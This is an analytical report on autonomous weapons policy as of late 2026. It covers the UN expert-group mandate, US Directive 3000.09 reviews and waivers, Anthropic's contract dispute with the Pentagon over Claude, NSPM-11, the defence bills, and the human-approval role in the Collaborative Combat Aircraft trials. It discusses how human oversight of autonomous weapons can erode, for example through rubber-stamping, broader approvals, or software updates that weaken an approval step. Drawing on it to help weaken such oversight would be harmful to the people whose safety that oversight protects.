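On 21 November 2026 the parties instead gave their group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Supporters of a treaty got neither a commitment to negotiate nor a promise that the text would be legally binding. They did gain a broader mandate than the group's previous one, from 2023, which covered only a set of "elements" of an instrument.

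The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

Any one government may be able to block the final text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would also bind only the states that joined it. For now, a legal adviser has to apply the same international rules as before the conference.

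### Which American weapons need senior review

US policy adds a procedure to these rules. Under Directive 3000.09 in its 2023 version, the Department of Defense sends autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval unless they fall under an exemption. Applied to some typical weapons, the rules work out as follows:

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A munition that follows only the truck an operator has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous in every mode |
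| The same munition with a mode that searches for another truck | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base | No | It defends people against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at objects |
| A supervised gun that protects a deployed uncrewed vessel from drones | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
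| A supervised sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Yes | The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only objects as targets |
| An autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy radar | No | It uses neither lethal nor physical force, and its target is an object |

The exemptions mostly follow the moral arguments. They are broadest for supervised defences that shoot at objects, and none allows an autonomous weapon to target people. But the first row covers many weapons, including most drones with terminal guidance. These still need legal review and testing.

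A weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

In the first review, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. By the second review, the developers must have shown that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

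A company can build and demonstrate an autonomous prototype before any of these officials has to approve it. This is because formal development begins, for most programmes, only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The rule is sensible, but somebody has to decide when a software update is large enough to require a new review. If developers retrain a drone's recognition model for use in a different country, for example, both its algorithms and its surroundings have changed.

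The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must now notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. They recommend also requiring an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected, because an open-ended waiver could otherwise continue for years without scrutiny.

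### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its own limits on military use of Claude, its model in the Maven targeting system. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. ARI cites reports that the military had also used Claude in Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

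Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden, but objected in principle to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

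Anthropic's argument has some force because a developer often knows better than its customers how a model fails. A model that summarises intelligence reports well may be untested at telling military trucks from civilian ones. The Pentagon's argument is about democratic control, since voters can replace a government that uses weapons badly but cannot replace a supplier. The supplier also may not know enough about a secret operation to judge it.

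The disagreement over weapons was narrower than it seemed. Claude reportedly suggested targets for people to approve, which the restriction on fully autonomous weapons did not prohibit. The Pentagon's directive already required senior review of most autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its directive alone, whereas changing a contract requires the supplier's agreement. This gave Anthropic a reason to want the limit in the contract, even if the Pentagon's intentions were good, and gave the Pentagon a reason to refuse it.

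On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Both rulings were interim, and neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons were reliable enough to use.

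The Pentagon's position became general policy on 5 June, when the president signed the memorandum NSPM-11. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

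Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the memorandum as ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself is less explicit. It clearly covers a remote off-switch, but may not cover a restriction that both parties accepted when they signed the contract. A cautious supplier may conclude that the only safe way to keep a limit is to decline the work.

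### The order to update the directive

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and review it every year. The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not specify whether senior review is one of them. It also requires military AI to be controllable, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The Pentagon could follow these instructions by speeding up the paperwork or dropping most of the senior reviews.

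It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. A reviewer should check the department's public directives website for a later version before relying on the 2023 text. Congressional staff can also ask their defence committees. As Basumallik and colleagues note, an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

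Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the order a week after the president signed it. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June and published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned that a hasty update could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also warned that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would restrict US access to its bases or airspace.

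Gallego asked what would prevent friendly fire, including errors in targets recommended by software. He also asked whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. His argument should appeal even to a commander uninterested in the ethics of autonomy. The Patriot shootdowns support his concern about friendly fire. But he wrote before any revision existed, so his letter identifies risks and does not show that the Pentagon has weakened its safeguards.

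### The defence bill

An official can change a directive with a signature, but changing a law takes an act of Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would put many of the directive's requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Much of the text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill would also commit the Pentagon to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, so neither bill opposes autonomous weapons as such.

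The bill's specific requirements are its most useful parts. Weapons would have to let people supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and would need a fail-safe that enables manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register would track failures and near misses. These records would help investigators determine whether the operator, the commander or the software's developer made the mistake. The bill would also give the Pentagon's testing office more work, although the administration had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

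Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". How strict this ban is depends on what "appropriate" means. The bill is much clearer about nuclear weapons. It forbids using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate one, but does not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

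Small Wars Journal concluded that the bill's language would effectively override NSPM-11 by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. The bill would probably prevent their complete removal, but a supervisor with a stop button might satisfy its requirements without approving any target, so it would not put a person in the loop for each engagement. It could still be stricter than the directive on munitions that keep attacking after the link fails, depending on whether a stop command that jamming can block counts as a method of intervention.

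The House committee's less detailed version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate version does not address the directive's waivers, so it is uncertain whether they would survive.

Three House members from both parties proposed a more specific bill in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, with an exemption for missile defence. The word "or" means that oversight alone would be enough. For the first five years, the bill would also make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI.

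This second requirement is better because it covers evidence as well as a person's presence. But it might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because the outdated map reportedly behind that strike could have counted as a non-AI source. The bill would work better if it required a source that was recent and independent of the data behind the proposal.

Congress had not enacted the annual defence bill by 8 December 2026. A new House text of that date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was awaiting a vote. Its table of contents lists autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. The House and Senate committees started from very different rules on autonomous weapons, so a reviewer would need to find the Senate committee's requirements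 in the enacted text before treating them as law.

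## Why many prototypes keep a person in the decision

Neither the law of war nor US policy requires a person to approve every attack, but the designers of many new weapons keep a person in the decision. Their reasons matter to buyers, because if the person is there only until the software improves, an update may remove that role a few years later.

### Counts of systems by human role

The best public count is old. It comes from SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), for which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute collected data on 381 military systems with some autonomous function. In 154 of them, software handled at least part of the targeting. SIPRI sorted these by what remained for a person to do:

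| Role of the person | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Decides whether to attack, with software as an aid | 50 |
| Receives help from software, but the weapon may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Supervises at most, because the weapon can attack without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Receives target information from a surveillance system | 24 |

Without the surveillance systems, 130 weapons remain. Between 38 and 62 per cent of them kept a person in the decision, depending on how many of the 31 unclear ones did. Human approval was therefore common in 2017 but not clearly the norm. Most of the 49 weapons that could attack alone were defences against incoming projectiles, like the Phalanx, and crews generally supervised them.

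SIPRI left out guided munitions such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, and more than half of its 381 systems were finished products rather than prototypes. The count also predates the V2U and the ALMA, and nobody seems to have published a newer one that sorts weapons by human role. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes more producers, and weapons that operate over larger areas for longer. SIPRI's shares are therefore probably out of date, but the current ones are hard to guess.

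Counts of research projects are less direct evidence. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the US military's 2020 research budget for keywords. Of 2,312 research components, the smallest items in the budget documents, 789 matched words related to autonomy and 287 words related to AI. The autonomy list included "human-in-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop", but also "algorithm" and "unmanned", so a match does not show who would decide on an attack. Programme managers may also have added fashionable terms to projects with little AI. Still, the researchers found that human-machine collaboration was a theme across the programmes.

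Atlantic Council (2023) lists seven countries with at least one active loyal-wingman programme: the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India. Bajak (*Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, 2023) reported that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people supervise drones, told Bajak that the Pentagon's AI at the time "augments people" and was not "running around on its own".

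All these figures exclude secret programmes, which could well include the most autonomous weapons. Manufacturers also describe their own products, and Just Security warns that they will often choose whatever terms win contracts. Those terms can understate or overstate a weapon's autonomy, since "semi-autonomous" may reassure a legislator while "autonomous" may impress an investor. SIPRI tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded their reliability, but it often had to rely on company websites and press releases.

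### What the Collaborative Combat Aircraft does by itself

The best-documented prototype that keeps a person in the decision is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters. Its two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which began them that October, according to DefenseScoop. The Air Force has since ordered both into production. It plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

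The software has two parts, as the retired Air Force general Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, explains. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a task, such as intercepting another aircraft. Anduril deliberately did not build a stick and throttle for a remote pilot, so the person in charge gives the aircraft a goal instead of steering it. The work divides roughly like this:

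| Task | Software | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying | Holds position and avoids other traffic | Assigns a goal |
| Sensing | Takes in target tracks and helps to identify threats | Judges whether an aircraft is hostile |
| Deciding to attack | May recommend an attack | Authorises or refuses the release of a weapon |
| Firing | Carries out the launch sequence | Sets the limits beforehand |

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White said that the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the pilot picks one enemy aircraft and the software picks when to fire, since US policy allows a semi-autonomous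 weapon to choose that moment. But if the parameters were "any hostile aircraft in this block of airspace for the next ten minutes", the pilot would have approved a class of targets, and the CCA would be an autonomous weapon. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the list of parameters a pilot can set.

Directive 3000.09 does not require the Air Force to make this promise. The directive's 2023 version permits autonomous weapons, mostly after senior review, although Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026), an account of a conference panel, describes it as requiring humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. The Air Force's rule for the CCA is stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could seek approval to relax its rule without any change to the directive.

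### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 tested

The first trials tested whether the software could fly the aircraft and follow orders. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reported that Anduril emphasised that its drone's first flight was semi-autonomous. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A carried out a set of test tasks with Shield AI's software, then repeated them with Anduril's in the same flight. That month General Atomics announced that an F-22 pilot had given orders in flight to its MQ-20 drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*.

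A test squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida used two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCAs. An F-15E and an F-16 worked with the drones in a two-against-two scenario, with opponents too far away for the pilots to see. The squadron mainly wanted to learn how much work a pilot can handle while directing drones and flying a fighter. It then recommended ways for the cockpit to display what the software is doing and will do next. Major Trent McMullen, who helped lead the work, said that creating the AI agents had been easier than making them work with old hardware and data links.

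The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) reports that a YFQ-44A had fired its first missile by mid-July. TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* quotes Anduril as saying that its software received a target track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired as instructed. On 1 December, Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026) reported that General Atomics' YFQ-42A had fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay.

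Both aircraft fired at digital targets, so nobody had to work out whether a real aircraft was hostile. The firings are good evidence that the aircraft can carry out an order to shoot, but almost no evidence about the quality of the order. The operator in the July test may also have had an easier job than a fighter pilot would. According to Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, an F-22 pilot did not control a YFQ-44A from the cockpit until October, so the July operator was probably on the ground with nothing else to fly.

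A more demanding test would give several CCAs to a pilot who is also flying a fighter, in airspace with friendly, civilian and enemy aircraft. Larger trials could provide this. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans to fly CCAs with crewed aircraft in the exercise Emerald Flag, and Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four CCAs are taking part in their largest evaluation so far. The most useful result would be the number of times pilots authorised a shot at the wrong aircraft.

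### How well the explanations fit

Unreliable target identification explains well why some prototypes keep a person in the decision. SIPRI found that recognition software compared sensor data with stored templates, and that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. South Korea's sentry gun could detect people but not identify which were soldiers, and it needed a human command to fire. The reliability of identification also explains why some weapons could attack without a human command, since very few harmless objects look like an incoming rocket.

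In 2017 machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experiments, but developers have since put trained models into drones such as the ALMA. If poor identification were the only reason for human approval, approval should be disappearing first where recognition has improved most. The CCA is not an obvious candidate for dropping approval, even though the sky is much less cluttered than a road, because the Vincennes and Patriot crews misidentified three aircraft in an open sky.

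A less familiar reason is that keeping a person in the decision can reduce the testing needed to prove safety. Suppose the Air Force wanted to be 95 per cent confident that CCA software, acting alone, would choose a wrong shot less than once in 1,000 decisions. It would need about 3,000 test decisions without an error. If a pilot caught four out of every five errors, the software could make one error in 200 decisions and the pair would still meet the same standard, so about 600 error-free tests would be enough.

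Each new version brings the same reduction in testing. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, wants crews to fly, report problems and have improved software the next day. Nobody could repeat 3,000 live tests overnight, although simulations might cover some of them. Relying on a pilot is an easier substitute for those tests, but only if someone has measured whether pilots catch four errors in five.

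Manufacturers have another motive to keep a person in the decision, because doing so can exempt a weapon from the Pentagon's senior review. But a company can build a prototype without that review, so the requirement cannot directly explain why a prototype has a human approval step. Companies may build prototypes to resemble the product they hope to sell. Anduril's Altius is an exception, since it can reportedly do more by itself than its users allow. The prospect of a review evidently does not deter everyone. Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually count as fully autonomous weapons.

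It is harder to tell whether commanders really want to keep responsibility, because an air force has good reason to announce that people remain in charge for the sake of public relations. The best evidence that they do comes from Eglin, where McMullen's team made its AI agents request permission even before simulated shots. Safety did not require this, since nobody could have been hurt. The team may just have wanted to practise the procedure it would use in combat, but that would still mean it expected to require permission there.

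However, a person can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot. Colonel Alec Spencer, whose office decides which weapons an aircraft may carry, told the conference panel that engineers describe the remaining risk to him and he accepts it on behalf of the Air Force. A commander could accept the risk of an autonomous weapon in the same way. The wish for clear responsibility therefore does not explain why the named person who signs for a weapon also has to look at every target.

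The issue of trust applies closely to the CCA. According to Cantwell, pilots at first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible. As they gained confidence through repetition, especially in virtual environments, they asked for less data. This made their work easier but left them with less information that might reveal a mistake. CSET warned in 2020 that people tend to both mistrust and overtrust technology. Military research had paid little attention to this problem. Of the 789 autonomy-related components that Konaev and colleagues found, only 18 mentioned the word "trust".

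If prototypes require human approval mainly because pilots distrust the software, the requirement is likely to be temporary, since trust can grow with use whether or not the software deserves it. McMullen wants pilots to be able to ask an AI agent after a mission why it made a decision, as they would ask another pilot. The agent's explanation would give them a better basis for trust than a long run of uneventful flights, but only if it reflects the actual reasons for the decision.

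The most attractive explanation, plausible but largely untested, is that people and machines do better together than either does alone. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage the programme, wants machines to take over procedural tasks so that people can concentrate on judgement. Neither the Eglin trial, which focused on pilots' workload, nor the published DASH results settle whether mixed teams do better. A proper test would compare four crewed fighters, two crewed fighters with two drones, and four drones alone on the same mission, and would count losses and wrong shots as well as enemy aircraft destroyed.

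Many prototypes probably keep a person in the decision mainly because they identify targets unreliably and it is hard to prove that they work. These reasons fit both the weapons that have an approval step and the rocket defences that lack one, since a rocket is easy to recognise and engineers can repeatedly test a gun against rockets. Trust may explain how much information and control pilots want, but it is a poor measure of whether pilots are still needed.

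### Pressures to remove the approval

Pilots are expensive, and there are too few of them. If 500 CCAs are in the air and each pilot directs two, 250 pilots are supervising drones while flying their own aircraft. Giving each pilot four drones halves the number of pilots needed but doubles the requests for approval each one receives. An air force that has lost pilots in the first week of a war would be very tempted to let the drones act without a pilot's approval.

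The argument for removing the person to save time is stronger in some fights than in others. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, get 6 kilometres closer in ten seconds. A pilot who spends those ten seconds on a request for permission uses up a tenth of the distance if the jets start 60 kilometres apart, but has no time to ask if they start 6 kilometres apart. Even at long range, ten seconds may decide who fires first if the enemy's drones do not have to wait for a person's approval.

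Crews of the defences in SIPRI's count have so far used the autonomous mode only when an attack would come too quickly for people to respond. ARI argues that supervision at such speeds turns into rubber-stamping. If so, a force must either trust the software or stay out of situations in which nobody can check it, and staying out may mean losing aircraft or a base.

Fear of a rival's lead affects the whole CCA programme, which Borger described as a way to "claw back" an advantage that other countries have eroded by building more and better aircraft and weapons. This is mainly a reason to build more aircraft faster, which a force can do while keeping human approval. China and Russia also have teaming programmes to develop loyal wingmen. But neither side can inspect the other's software, so a government that suspects its rival has dropped the approval step may drop its own as a precaution. A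 public promise to keep the step would do little to reassure the other side.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon acted on this fear in August 2023, when Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, and he found little dispute that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.

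Nearly three years later, that had not visibly happened. Just Security concluded in mid-2026 that US forces did not seem to have authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, although the Pentagon had not said so directly. By then the White House was pressing for faster deployment.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth drew on the war in Ukraine and thought its main lesson was the need to adapt quickly rather than the value of any one drone. The command would both buy and use drones, so that operators and engineers could improve them together. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each armed service will also set up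 its own component of the command.

A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the schedule calls for talks with Congress by the end of December 2026, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command requires legislation, but if Congress passes none, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so some version of the organisation could probably start anyway.

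The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, but it does not specify who will decide on attacks. Replicator did not specify this either, but a permanent command will have far more influence over who decides because it can shape training and tactics as well as purchases. The plan includes new career fields for robotics specialists, which could supply the operators that large numbers of drones require. Legislators who want a person in the decision could ask how many operators are planned as well as how many drones.

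### Whether teaming will last

Some analysts regard teaming as a lasting division of labour. SCSP (2024), a US policy group, expects interdependent human-machine teams to be a key part of Western efforts to deter or win a major war. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a US military vision in which intelligent machines are more than tools. On this view, software and the people who work with it will both keep improving, and commanders will still want human judgement in unforeseen situations.

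Others, including the experts who spoke to Bajak and the Air Force planners of 2009, have regarded teaming as a stage before fuller autonomy. Stop Killer Robots describes growing areas and flight times, which is consistent with this view because each human decision then covers a larger area for longer.

Past changes in human control have not all gone in one direction. The Patriot shootdowns led to calls for more operator control, while the reported test near Bakhmut removed human approval. These are only two cases, and they involve very different weapons.

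A better test would follow the same weapons over time and record whether a software or policy change later removed the approval step. Researchers could start with SIPRI's 50 decision aids. If 5 of them could now attack without approval, the removal rate would be about 1 per cent a year, and teaming would look durable. If 25 could, teaming would look much more like a temporary stage. The researchers would also have to count weapons that gained an approval step, and include successor models, since a manufacturer may leave an old weapon unchanged but drop the approval step from its replacement.

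If armed forces stop requiring human approval, the timing would help to explain why. If they keep it even after their software has beaten operators in fair tests, they must value something besides accuracy, such as responsibility. If they drop it soon after the software improves, the person was mainly a safeguard against bad software. If they drop it in the middle of a war when the software hasn't improved, the cause was probably a shortage of people or time.

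A military can also keep the approval step but let each approval cover more attacks. Suppose a squadron carries out 40 attacks and its pilots approve each one. Three years later it carries out another 40, but the pilots approve only four missions of ten attacks each. Officials could still truthfully say that a human had authorised every attack, so researchers should record the number of attacks per approval. Because operators are scarce and promising human control is politically useful, a gradual change like this seems more likely than an open decision to remove people.

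The CCA's design would make either change technically easy. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft, can license it from any of six companies, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. If the approval step is part of that software, a routine update could weaken it without any change to the aircraft. Buyers can reduce this risk by putting the step in a separate component that the government controls and requiring a named official to sign off on any change to it.
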